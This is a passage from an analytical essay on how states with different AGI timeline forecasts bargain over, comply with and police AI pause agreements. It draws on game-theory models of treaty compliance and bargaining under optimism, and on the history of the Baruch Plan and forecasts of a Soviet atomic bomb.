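
In the second case, State A only narrowly chooses to comply, and it would break the deal if its median forecast were two months later. State B accelerates because it expects many profitable years and little immediate danger.

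The date a state expects AGI affects its compliance only if its incentives when AGI arrives conflict with its incentives beforehand. If states are better off with restraint in both periods, they will all comply whatever date they expect, and if they are better off accelerating in both, none will.

Because the states know each other's forecasts, one state's reason to cheat can become a reason for both. In the first case, State B can work out from State A's forecast that State A will accelerate. State B will then face the harm c anyway, so it will stay at the baseline only if doing so earns at least 0.37 points a year more than accelerating. Otherwise it will break a deal that it would have kept with a partner that shared its forecast.

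### When cheating brings a response

So far, each state has chosen one course and followed it until AGI arrived, so the rival never reacted to cheating. Abraham and colleagues also consider a "grim trigger", a strategy in which both countries show restraint until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. Compliance then pays when

c + (p/(1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

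The left side is what a state loses if its cheating starts a permanent race, and the right side is what it gains in the one round before its rival reacts.

This threat is enough to deter State A in the first case. Leaving ordinary returns aside, State A gains 16 from cheating only if AGI arrives before State B responds. If State B takes a year to respond, State A puts the chance of that at 20.6%, so its expected gain is 3.3, while it is certain to lose 10 from the race that follows. Cheating would benefit State A only if State B took more than 4.2 years to respond.

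If c were 3 instead of 10, a response would deter State A only if it came within 11 months, and State B only if it came within 9 years. Inspectors therefore have to work to State A's timetable, even though State B may think this speed is unnecessary and resent paying its share of the cost.

The threat of a permanent race may still fail to deter State B in the second case. Suppose accelerating earns a country an extra point a year whether one country does it or both. In a permanent race, State B would then gain about 43 extra points before AGI arrived and lose 20 when it did. It would prefer that race to the deal, so it would not want to sign without compensation. A payment of about 0.55 points a year would keep State B in the deal, provided State A stopped paying as soon as State B accelerated.

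Repeated interaction doesn't always encourage restraint. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China in a game where mutual cooperation gives the fastest economic growth but the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the competition worse, as does the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. In the model, the cumulative risk of misuse, loss of control or proliferation could instead create the conditions for cooperation.

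### Leaders and laggards

The RAND model treats the two countries as equals at the start. Roussel and colleagues, whose preprint has not been through peer review, let one of them lead. In their model, a state pauses if it thinks the harm from losing control of superintelligence, measured against the value of a safe win, is at least

k × (rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice) − 1

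The multiplier k depends on what the rival does:

k = W(1 − e^(−b)) / (1 − s) if the rival pauses

k = sW(e^b − 1) / (1 − s) if the rival races

W is the size of the winner's advantage (1 if the winner takes everything), and s is the chance that racing ends safely, which the paper sets at 0.85. The speed advantage from racing is b = (1 − s)/σ, where σ is uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. With W = 1 and σ = 0.1, k is 5.2 if the rival pauses and 19.7 if it races.

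| Harm needed for a state to pause | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Any harm | 1.4 |
| Laggard with a 12% chance of winning | 3.6 | 16.4 |

If equal states both put the harm between 1.6 and 8.9, each will keep to a pause as long as it expects the other to, but if they lose that trust, both will race. If one state has a strong lead and the harm is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses even though it knows that the laggard will race. Roussel and colleagues call this "subversion", because the laggard exploits the leader's caution to try to overtake it. If the harm is above 3.6, both pause.

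These thresholds assume that both states see the same harm. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work, but conjecture that they would affect whether a moratorium is rational. Each threshold depends only on a state's own view of the harm, so one can insert a different value for each state. If the leader puts the harm at 5 and the laggard puts it at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races, but if they swap beliefs, both pause.

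The model does not include a date for superintelligence's arrival, so timelines can affect its results only indirectly. A government that expects superintelligence decades from now might expect less harm from it because the world would have had more time to prepare. The dangerous combination would then be a leader with a short timeline and a laggard with a long one, because the leader's restraint alone would not save the deal.

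### Growing computing power weakens a pause

A pause that both states have reason to keep at first may later become too expensive to police. In Gan's model, this happens because computing power keeps growing, which leaves less time to respond to cheating.

In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both countries pause and 1.0 if both race. If one cheats while the other keeps waiting, the cheat gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If monitors discover the cheating in time, the other country restarts development, since racing gets it 1.0 instead of 0.6. A country considering cheating therefore chooses between a certain 2.5 and a gamble that yields 3.2 if it goes undetected and 1.0 if it is caught. A 32% chance of discovery is enough to make the gamble unattractive, but at that rate a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

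The less time there is to catch a cheat, the more monitoring the countries need. But neither will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by pausing instead of racing. With Gan's costs, spending that much deters cheating only if the countries have at least 6.9 months to respond. At the start, a follower that cheats would need 12 months to catch up, but by month 18.9 it would need only 6.9. After that, more monitoring could still deter cheating, but the countries would rather race than pay for it.

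| Version of Gan's example | Last date at which the deal can be kept |
|---|---|
| Main example | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Restarting development takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

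Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer. Gan lowers the assumed chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. The deal then needs less monitoring, and both countries are willing to pay for more of it. The figure for cheaper monitoring is limited by the example's 36-month pause, since a country that started cheating after month 31.8 could not catch up before the pause ended.

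Gan chose the values that countries place on each outcome, the cost of monitoring and the 12 months allowed for answering a breach by the leader. The follower's six-month lag and initial 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan fitted the model's rates of progress to them. The example also assumes that overtaking the frozen leader brings a decisive benefit, even if the lead is temporary. In the physical model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first after the pause ends, so this kind of cheating would achieve nothing if only finishing first mattered.

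Different timelines could matter in Gan's game by changing how dangerous each government thinks a race would be. Gan assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. Suppose State B's long timeline leads it to put the chance at 20%. It then gains only 0.9 from the pause instead of 1.5. Gan's formula now requires a window of 17.3 months for detecting cheating, but only 12 months are available on the first day, so the deal fails at once. At half the monitoring cost, the requirement falls to 8.6 months and the deal lasts for about a year. This variation is not in Gan's paper, but it suggests that monitoring may have to be cheap before a government that sees less danger in a race will help pay for it.

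### Evidence lost during a pause

Suppose a five-year pause succeeds and the two governments meet to decide what to do next. State A says the pause prevented transformative AI, while State B says it wouldn't have arrived that soon anyway. Both expected no transformative AI during a successful pause, so its absence favours neither forecast.

Five years of unrestricted development without transformative AI would have been nearly three-to-one evidence for the longer timeline. That would have lowered an official's confidence in State A's arrival rate from 90% to 76%, whereas after a pause it is still 90%.

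The governments would also lose many of the earlier signs, because nobody would be building more capable systems to test. They could still learn from how people use existing AI. Finke argues that governments could also learn how restrictions affect safety research while those restrictions are in place, which would help them choose better conditions for lifting them. But he warns that a lack of accidents then would be weak evidence about whether unrestricted development was safe. It would be even weaker evidence about when transformative AI would arrive.

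A pause could even widen the disagreement without either state learning anything that should change the other's mind. In Gan's calibration, growing computing power doubles research capacity every year, so five years of accumulated hardware would multiply it by 32. If State A thinks computing power drives progress, it may expect transformative AI within months of the restart instead of three years. State B may think progress depends on ideas that won't come from more chips, and keep its 30-year median.

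A cap preserves more evidence about timelines because development continues up to the ceiling. With a ceiling just below transformative AI, State A would expect companies to reach the ceiling within five years, and State B would not. If companies do reach it in that time, State B has a strong reason to shorten its timeline while the cap still holds. If they don't, State A has the same reason to reconsider its timeline as it would have had without any restriction.

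### Renewal, withdrawal and notice

Finke recommends that a first agreement to limit AI should last five years. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the signatories could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice.

For the two states, the five-year review would reopen the original dispute. With the usual stake and yearly cost, a two-year extension of a complete pause would be worth +29.0 to State A and −3.5 to State B, so State B would need another payment to agree. Finke has in mind a milder limit on computing power, under which better algorithms and data would still improve AI. State B might extend this limit without payment if its yearly cost were no more than about 2.3 points.

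An expiry date can also weaken compliance before it arrives. Finke points out that if developers are confident that the states will not renew, they can use the final months to prepare for a rapid restart. If the states' timelines openly differed, developers would have that confidence early, since everyone would know that State B wanted to let the agreement lapse. Abraham and colleagues describe the extreme case, a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. Neither side has anything to lose by cheating in that round, so the threat of retaliation no longer deters cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. Real states have other relations to protect after an agreement expires, which should make the problem less severe.

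Finke assumes that signatories cannot shut down each other's AI development and therefore comply mainly to protect their reputations. The value of a good reputation depends on whether countries with advanced AI will still gain from trading with countries that lack it. State B can expect decades of ordinary trade before that matters, but State A expects it to matter in about three years and may doubt that anyone will care about its reputation once it has won.

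The notice period for withdrawal has to be short enough for signatories to respond to a country that never signed. Finke considers a case where such a country acquires enough chips to compete with the leading signatories. He recommends four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. By comparison, START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, required six months, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

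The two states would judge the same notice period differently. Suppose a country outside the agreement develops AI at full speed, and each state applies its own timeline to that country. State A sees a 7% chance that transformative AI will arrive during a four-month notice period and a 37% chance over two years. State B sees chances of 0.8% and 4.5%. If outsiders are the main worry, State A has much more reason than State B to want a quick exit. If State A worries more about State B leaving, it may want a long notice period so that it has time to prepare.

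Open withdrawal is less tempting than secret cheating because it lets the other side restart at the same time. By Gan's numbers, a country that withdrew would trade a pause worth 2.5 for a race worth 1.0. States are therefore most likely to use an exit clause if they have stopped valuing the pause, or never valued it without payment.

States may also disagree about whether a withdrawal is legitimate. North Korea left the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons in 2003, citing hostile US policy among its reasons, and many other members still do not recognise its departure. An AI treaty could produce similar arguments if State A saw a surprising result from a laboratory outside the agreement as an extraordinary event that justified withdrawal, and State B saw it as an ordinary product launch.

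Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. He also warns that a state is more likely to violate an agreement that leaves it too little freedom. That is a particular danger when timelines differ, because a state that changes its forecast after signing may no longer want the deal. Without a legal exit, it would have to keep the deal anyway or cheat.

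## Does open disagreement prevent a deal or postpone it?

Two governments that cannot agree on terms this year can meet again next year. By then one may have changed its forecast, or both may be running out of time. Whether different timelines prevent a deal or only postpone it therefore depends on what each side expects to gain by waiting. Economists first studied this question in lawsuits.

### Why some lawsuits go to trial

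In a model that goes back to William Landes and Richard Posner in the early 1970s, the two sides of a lawsuit can settle or let a judge decide. Yildiz (2010), in *Bargaining with Optimism*, sets out a simple version. Suppose a plaintiff claims $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. A plaintiff who sees a 70% chance of winning expects $60,000 from a trial and will not settle for less. A defendant who puts the plaintiff's chance at 40% expects the trial to cost $50,000 and will not pay more. They go to court. If their estimates were 60% and 50%, the plaintiff would take $50,000, the defendant would pay $60,000, and they could settle anywhere between. The condition for a settlement is

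plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate ≤ joint trial costs / award

With these costs, the two estimates can differ by up to 20 percentage points. The same condition applies to two states that both expect to win an AI race, with the costs of racing in place of the lawyers' fees.

Whether the two sides settle also depends on how the judge can divide the award. Suppose $100,000 is at stake, and the plaintiff is sure that the evidence will leave the judge 60% convinced, while the defendant is sure the figure will be 45%. If the judge must award everything or nothing, each side is certain of winning, and their expectations are $100,000 apart. If the judge can award in proportion to the evidence, they are only $15,000 apart and can settle. Yildiz credits the general result to Andreoni and Madoff, who found in theory and in experiments that winner-take-all rules magnify the effects of optimism.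 Governments should likewise find it easier to settle if they expect the runner-up in an AI race to keep a share of the benefits than if they expect one winner to take everything.

Some litigants agree on a minimum and a maximum payment before going to court. This suits people who are both optimistic and averse to risk, because they can still bet on the verdict without risking everything. Two states could in principle race on similar terms. In the earlier race for a prize of 100, State A puts its chance of winning at 71% and State B puts its own at 63%. If each again values a share by its square root, guaranteeing the loser 20 would raise the value of the race, measured as an equally attractive certain share, from 50.6 to 58.6 for State A and from 40.3 to 53.4 for State B. They would still need some way to make the winner pay.

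### How well optimism explains failed talks

People can form different expectations from identical evidence because they are on different sides. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews experiments by the two researchers and their colleagues. In the best known, one student in each pair played a motorcyclist suing for $100,000 and the other played the car driver being sued. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, and each knew the other had read them. Before negotiating, the students estimated what a Texas judge had already decided to award and said what settlement they thought was fair. Both answers leaned towards the student's own side, and pairs with a larger bias were more likely to end without a settlement.

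The experimenters had assigned the roles at random, so the students' backgrounds could not explain the difference. Babcock and Loewenstein attribute it to selective evaluation of the evidence. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff found in *Creating Convergence* that a simple intervention can reduce the bias and help the parties settle. Studies of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania found that the professionals negotiating them had the bias too. People seem to recognise it in others but not in themselves.

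If governments form their AI timelines through this kind of wishful thinking, the leading state will tend to have a short timeline and its rival a long one, because an early finish helps the state that is ahead. That is the worst combination for a deal. But the experiments were about a claim for damages, and fear could just as easily push a government's forecast the other way.

Farber and Bazerman (1987), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, conclude that different expectations alone cannot explain why labour negotiations fail. The paper compares conventional arbitration, in which the arbitrator can impose any terms, with final-offer arbitration, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's last offer. It calculates that if both sides expected the same ruling, they would have more room to settle under conventional arbitration. That extra room should let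 them settle despite larger differences in expectations, yet unions and employers reach their own settlement much more often when the alternative is final-offer arbitration. Similarly, a wide gap between two governments' forecasts would not be enough to show that timelines caused an AI negotiation to fail.

### Why lasting optimism can produce a quick deal

The lawsuit model gives the parties one chance to settle before a judge decides, but governments can negotiate for years with no judge to rule at the end. *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* (Yildiz, 2003) models two people dividing a dollar that loses value every day they fail to agree. Each day, one of them is picked at random to make an offer. They disagree openly about who is likely to be picked, and the right to make an offer represents bargaining power in general.

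Suppose two people are splitting a dollar that is worth 100 cents today, 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Whoever makes tomorrow's offer can take everything, because the other person gets nothing by refusing. Each is sure of making that offer, so each wants at least 70 cents to settle today. Those claims add up to 140 cents, so they wait. Tomorrow one of them takes the whole dollar, by then worth 70 cents. They reach a deal, but a day late and at a loss of 30 cents, and both knew from the start that they would lose the day and the money.

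Now let the negotiation last four days, with the dollar worth 100, 70, 49 and about 34 cents. Each person is still sure of making every remaining offer. The result follows from working backwards:

- On day 3, each expects the whole dollar on day 4, so they do not agree.
- On day 2, each knows that refusing means waiting until day 4, when the dollar will have 49% of its day 2 value. Each therefore needs 49% to settle, and the person making the offer can keep only 51%.
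- On day 1, each is sure of making the day 2 offer, but that now brings just 51% of 70 cents, or about 36 cents. Two claims of 36 cents fit easily into a dollar, so they settle at once.

Both people are as overconfident as they were in the two-day version. But each now knows that the other will still be stubborn on day 2, so neither expects to gain enough that day to make waiting worthwhile.

Yildiz proves that this holds more generally. Let δ be the share of its value that the prize keeps from one round to the next, and let y be the amount by which the two people's chances of making an offer, as each sees their own, add up to more than 100%. On any day when they would agree, the shares that they expected beforehand add up to

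total claims today = 1 + y × (1 − δ × total claims tomorrow)

If tomorrow's claims add up to at least the whole prize, the bracket is at most 1 − δ, or 0.1 when δ = 0.9. Even if both people are certain of making today's offer, their claims then add up to at most 1.1, which was worth at most 0.99 a day earlier. So they could have settled a day earlier, and by the same reasoning the day before that. They may still fail to agree near the end of the negotiation, but for at most six rounds when δ = 0.9. If their optimism will last for at least eight more rounds, they settle immediately.

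The theorem requires that there be only two people and that they not revise their beliefs much as they negotiate. According to Yildiz, Ali showed that three or more very optimistic parties can repeatedly fall back into deadlock, although the delays are shorter if they can make offers more often.

In the model in Ortner's *Optimism, Delay and (In)Efficiency in a Stochastic Model of Bargaining* (2012), two people may also delay a deal because the prize might grow, even when they would do better to settle. Suppose a prize of 84 has an even chance of growing to 100 in each round, and δ is again 0.9. Waiting is worth 82 to the pair, so they should take the 84. But if each is sure of making the next offer, they expect a total of 86 from waiting, so they wait. An agreement on AI might likewise become more valuable as AI becomes more powerful. Ortner finds that these wasteful delays disappear when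 the parties can make offers very frequently, which is a modest argument for keeping negotiators in permanent contact.

### Waiting for the other side to learn

Optimism causes delay when each side expects events to change the other's mind. In *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz, 2004), two negotiators learn about their bargaining power by seeing who gets to make offers. Each believes the evidence will prove them right, so each waits for the other to be persuaded. Both can work out at the start when they will settle, but they can't settle sooner because they disagree about what the terms will be on that date.

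The date of a deal depends on how fast the states learn. At first, each new observation changes their beliefs a lot, and waiting seems worthwhile. Later observations change them less, until each state would lose more by waiting another round than it can hope to gain from the other changing its mind.

Suppose each side thinks it has an 80% chance of making any future offer, and holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten earlier observations. If the prize loses 1% of its value each round, the bounds in Yildiz's 2010 survey imply that the two sides settle between rounds 7 and 13. By then the prize has lost 7% to 12% of its value. They still disagree when they settle, since the chances they give themselves add up to between 126% and 135%, down from 160% at the start. It would take 584 rounds for their disagreement to become too small to cause any delay. Negotiators may therefore only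 need to wait until neither government expects to change the other's mind soon, rather than until both agree on a date for transformative AI.

Firm beliefs make it easier to reach a deal early. If each side held its 80% estimate as firmly as if it rested on a hundred observations, they would settle at once. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI risk, eight weeks of reading and argument barely changed either group's views. Governments that are just as hard to persuade would have little reason to delay a deal in the hope that the other side will change its mind. The risk of delay is greater if both sides think the next year or two of AI progress will be decisive and each expects it to confirm its own forecast.

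Yildiz reports that Watanabe fitted a model of this kind to medical malpractice cases filed in Florida between 1985 and 1999. Watanabe estimated that the average plaintiff initially saw a 96% chance of winning in court, while the average defendant put the plaintiff's chance at 30%. The true chance was about 50%. Settlements came 1.7 years late on average. Watanabe inferred these beliefs by fitting the model, not by surveying the parties, but they suggest that a very large disagreement can end in a late deal.

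### Deadlines and elections

In *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining*, Simsek and Yildiz (2014) use optimism to explain why so many deals come at the last minute. Ann and Bob must divide a dollar by a deadline, when each expects to have three-quarters of the bargaining power. If a dollar at the deadline is worth more than two-thirds of a dollar today, each expects waiting to be worth more than 50 cents today, so no immediate split satisfies both. At the deadline they can see how much bargaining power each has, and failure would leave both with nothing, so they settle.

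An upcoming event that will fix bargaining power for a long time also delays agreement. Simsek and Yildiz cite a finding by Mayhew that, between 1947 and 1990, US Congresses passed 25% fewer important laws in the two years before a presidential election than in the two years after. In late 1999, for example, House Republicans were reluctant to negotiate over tax cuts with President Clinton because they hoped to win the presidency. They won and passed large tax cuts in 2001. Governments might also put off an AI agreement until after an election, or until the next generation of AI systems if both thought it would show who was ahead.

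Such waiting is less attractive when transformative AI might arrive first. In Simsek and Yildiz's model, the chance that talks will end abruptly adds to the discount rate. With an ordinary discount rate of 5% a year, State A discounts a later deal at 28.1% a year and State B at 7.3%. Suppose that each state, like Ann and Bob, expects to have three-quarters of the bargaining power after the event, and that AI's arrival would leave both states with nothing. The table shows how far off the event can be before they would rather settle today.

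| Median timelines | Longest wait |
|---|---|
| Both 3 years | 1.4 years |
| 3 years and 30 years | 2.5 years |
| Both 30 years | 5.5 years |

In this case, a long timeline delays a deal whether or not the other state shares it. Two governments that agreed advanced AI was 30 years away would wait the longest.

Transformative AI itself would make a poor deadline, because nobody knows when it will arrive. The more uncertain a deadline is, the less it affects the parties. State A might think the deadline was close while State B still expected decades of talks.

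### What the arrival of AI does to the talks

Transformative AI might end the negotiation and leave both states with nothing, for example through a loss of control. In the 2003 paper, Yildiz finds that disagreement between negotiators about how likely their talks are to break down in this way never causes delay, however large the disagreement and however short the negotiation. Each side acts on its own forecast, and the side that fears a breakdown more concedes more.

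The same theory gives the terms. If the states can make offers frequently, they settle on the split at which a short wait would cost both the same:

0.231 × State A's share = 0.0231 × State B's share

State A therefore gets one-eleventh of the gains. The five-year pause was worth 39.4 to the two states together, so State A would keep 3.6 of that and pay State B 44.9. If both also discounted the future at 5% a year, State A would keep about 8. A government that admits to a short timeline gets a worse deal, so it has a reason to claim a longer one. Yildiz expects delays when the parties can bluff about their beliefs.

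The prospect of winning a race changes the result, because a state can race without its rival's consent. In the four-day example, each person gave up hope of a better deal because the other would remain stubborn, but a rival's stubbornness in negotiations doesn't reduce what a state expects to win in a race. Yildiz warns that his main theorem covers only optimism about shares in a future agreement, and that parties who expect to take an outside option may wait for it regardless of how long the other side's optimism lasts. In one of his examples, each party is sure that it will soon have an alternative that the other thinks worthless. If each alternative is worth 60% of the prize and δ is 0.9, each party wants 54% to settle now, so there is no deal. Two states that both expect to win a race, and to lose little by racing, are in much the same position, and their disagreement can prevent a deal.

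The outcome depends partly on whether both states expect to gain from racing. In another of Yildiz's examples, one side is sure it can always walk away with something valuable, the other thinks this is false, and neither has any other reason for optimism. If the time allowed for talks is long enough, they end on the first day, either in a deal or with the confident side walking out.

Winning the race might not end the bargaining either. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that a state with huge economic and military advantages from AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. If he is right, AGI would change the two states' bargaining power, much as an election does in Congress, and they would have to negotiate again. They might still postpone a deal until AGI arrived, which would be too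 late for a pause.

### One wait, two expectations

A model by Thanassoulis, which Yildiz simplifies in his survey, closely resembles a disagreement about timelines. A seller and a buyer haggle over a price while a second buyer may or may not exist. If the second buyer turns up, competition gives the seller the whole gain from the sale. The seller is more confident than the buyer that this will happen. Each day that nobody arrives makes both sides less confident that anyone will, and eventually they settle.

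To apply this to AI, suppose the leader takes the whole prize if transformative AI arrives before the two states settle. Both agree that AI will arrive either at State A's rate or never, but the leader is 90% confident in that rate and its rival only 10%. With a discount rate of 5%, Yildiz's version of the model implies that they settle at once, though by a narrow margin. With a discount rate of 3%, they wait about 13 years, by which time the leader's confidence has fallen to 31%.

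At the start of those 13 years, the rival sees a 90% chance that the two states will reach the settlement. The leader sees a 15% chance, because it expects AI to arrive first. So the rival thinks they are postponing a deal, while the leader thinks they are probably giving one up.

A state that fears AI and expects it soon is in a weaker bargaining position. Suppose it would take five years of test results to persuade State B that the danger is near. State A thinks there is a 68.5% chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so it puts the chance of the evidence persuading State B in time at less than one in three. State B thinks there is an 89% chance that the talks will still be going on after those five years. State A therefore has good reason to accept poor terms today, while State B has little reason to hurry.

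If State B refuses even those terms, State A could turn to force. In the same volume as Fearon's argument, Mueller stresses that leaders' beliefs about AGI can matter as much as its actual capabilities. A government might attack because it fears that a rival will soon be able to disarm it, even if no AI could make that possible. State A would feel that pressure long before State B.

### What the dispute about war adds

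Fearon argued in 1995 that when two fully rational states both expect to win a war, it is because one of them is hiding or misstating private information. Fey and Ramsay took this argument further in 2007 with a model in which either state can avoid war by choosing to negotiate, so war happens only if both choose to fight. Each state can then infer from the other's willingness to fight that the other is confident. By reasoning like Aumann's, two states with a common prior cannot both learn this and still expect to gain from fighting, so mutual optimism cannot cause a war under these assumptions.

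This argument does not rule out a race between states with openly different timelines. When their priors differ, each state already knows that the other is confident and has discounted that confidence. One state can also start a race alone, leaving the other to choose between racing and falling behind.

In Smith and Stam's 2004 model, two sides with different priors can go to war because they disagree. Each battle gives them evidence that brings their expectations closer together, until they are close enough to settle. An AI race could also narrow the disagreement between two governments if it produced clear results along the way and both interpreted them similarly.

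The states might not have to learn very much before a deal becomes possible. When each expected to lose 15 points from a race, the minimum shares of the prize they would accept added up to 4.6 points more than was available. State B could close that gap by shortening its median timeline from 30 years to 17, or State A could close it by lengthening its own from 3 years to 3.7.

Kreps and Brundage disagree about whether governments would learn anything from a race in time. Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, when states may misjudge each other, and that a faster and more transparent race could give them shared expectations. Brundage thinks speed is the danger, because rivals cut corners on safety to keep up. He expects AI to be able to do most economically valuable work done on a computer by 2027. If that forecast is even roughly right, State B would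 have very little time to learn from the race before it was over.

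## Did different expectations about a technology block earlier agreements?

In theory, governments that expect a technology to arrive at different times may fail to reach a deal, reach one late, or reach one more easily. It is hard to tell which happened in a real negotiation, because governments that disagree about a technology usually disagree about other things too. The talks over the atomic bomb, deep-seabed mining and missile defence left enough evidence to attempt an answer.

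### Four years or twenty for a Soviet bomb

When the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, no other country had any. An agreement to put atomic energy under international control would end that monopoly, so how much the United States would give up by agreeing depended on how long the monopoly would otherwise last. It would be giving up a lasting advantage if the Soviet Union needed 20 years to build a bomb, but one it was about to lose anyway if the Soviet Union needed only four.

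American officials disagreed from the start about how soon the Soviets could build an atomic bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed much of the government's wartime science, advised Secretary of War Henry Stimson in September 1944 that it could take three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought it would take twenty. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Bush and Conant concluded that only a free exchange of scientific information, under an international body with access to every laboratory, might prevent an arms race. Groves concluded that the bomb would give the United States a long-term military and diplomatic advantage.

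The historian Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects many of the forecasts that followed.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | September 1944 | 3 to 4 years | 1947–48 |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years | 1950–65 |
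| The physicist Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years, if done in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
| The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | About 5 years | Mid-1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Bush and Conant's forecast came closest, though it was slightly too early if counted from the date of their advice. Some of the gap between their forecast and Groves's arose because they were estimating what the Soviets could do, while he was usually estimating what the Soviets would do. Gordin finds that forecasters throughout the debate rarely said whether they meant a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and that "five years" remained a popular answer from 1945 to 1948 without anyone subtracting the years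 that had passed.

Groves had consulted people who should have known how quickly the Soviets could build atomic plants. Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, describes his call in May 1945 to an official of DuPont, which had built the plutonium plant at Hanford. The official told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build such a plant, even with the blueprints. On 1 June, four industrialists spoke to the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials considering atomic policy. DuPont's president thought the Soviets would need at least four or five years to build a plant like Hanford if they had the basic plans. Union Carbide's vice president thought they would need at least ten years to build a uranium separation plant like Oak Ridge's without American knowledge.

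According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the committee left believing that the American lead was three to ten years. Groves heard the same testimony and became more confident that it was twenty. He thought the hard part of making a bomb was building the industry, his own speciality, while many physicists thought it was the physics. These physicists had also met the leading Soviet physicists before the war and rated them highly.

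Groves also directed a secret Anglo-American trust that had bought up 97% of the world's known uranium. This was a good reason to expect the Soviets to take longer, and the shortage did slow them down. Bethe and Seitz had listed access to uranium as a factor, so if Groves had told them about the trust, they would probably have moved towards his estimate and away from the right answer. Nobody had allowed for how much Stalin would take from a ruined civilian economy to build the bomb, or how hard he would drive the search for more uranium. Groves also knew more than anyone about Soviet spying on his project, but seems to have left it out of his forecasts.

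The armed services made forecasts that suited their interests, as did the students who played plaintiffs and defendants in the bargaining experiments. The Air Force, which would deliver atomic bombs, expected the Soviets to have one soon, while the Navy, which may have feared becoming obsolete, expected that to take a long time.

Most of this disagreement was in the open because it took place inside one government, but the Soviet timetable was secret. Moscow could learn what Groves thought from his testimony to Congress, while Americans could not see the Soviet decree of June 1946. It called for a bomb to be ready for testing by the start of 1948, which was too optimistic by more than a year and a half. When Foreign Minister Molotov hinted in November 1947 that the bomb was no longer a secret, Americans had good reason to discount it, since a country without a bomb would want to deter an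 attack by seeming to have one.

### What the forecasts did to the Baruch Plan

Some officials thought it made little difference whether the Soviet Union would take four years or twenty to build a bomb. Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, gave that range and said the date was "not nearly as important" as whether the Soviets would be cooperative partners when they succeeded. He proposed that the United States approach Moscow directly and offer to stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. His successor, Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*, concluded from the same range that the American monopoly would end within twenty years at most, so the government should try to prevent an arms race now.

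In March 1946, consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer drafted the first detailed American plan for controlling atomic energy. Their text, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive), acknowledges "valid differences of opinion" about how long other nations would need to catch up, and says the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years. Under the plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among several countries so that no country would be far ahead if the system collapsed. The consultants couldn't say how much the plan's disclosures would speed up a rival's bomb, but thought it might be by a year or so, or not significantly.

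The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. His speech, reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), said another country might need "several years" to build a bomb from scratch, but perhaps only 12 months if it seized one of the authority's plants. He therefore wanted swift and certain punishment, with no Security Council veto to protect a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once an adequate control system was working.

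The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later by proposing the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's taking effect, leave punishment to each country's own laws, and keep the Security Council veto (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Baruch's plan would first have required the Soviets to let outsiders survey their uranium while the Americans still had bombs, whereas Gromyko's would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before there was a tested system for detecting violations.

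Long forecasts may have encouraged the American terms. Zaidi and Dafoe find that officials mostly developed their policy on international control under the impression that a Soviet bomb was many years away. A slow transition looks safer if the rival is far behind. Officials also overestimated their own arsenal. A January 1946 military staff plan assumed 196 American bombs, when there were about seven. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state in July 1945, first hoped to use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. He came to support international control later that year after learning that the bomb did not help him in negotiations, not after learning how long the monopoly would last.

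But Bush, who had one of the shortest forecasts in Washington, also put American disarmament last in his own plan of November 1945. Scientists would first share basic research, then inspectors would begin work while governments gradually exchanged practical knowledge, and the United States would convert its bombs to peaceful uses only at the end. So Groves's forecast can't be the main reason the United States wouldn't disarm first.

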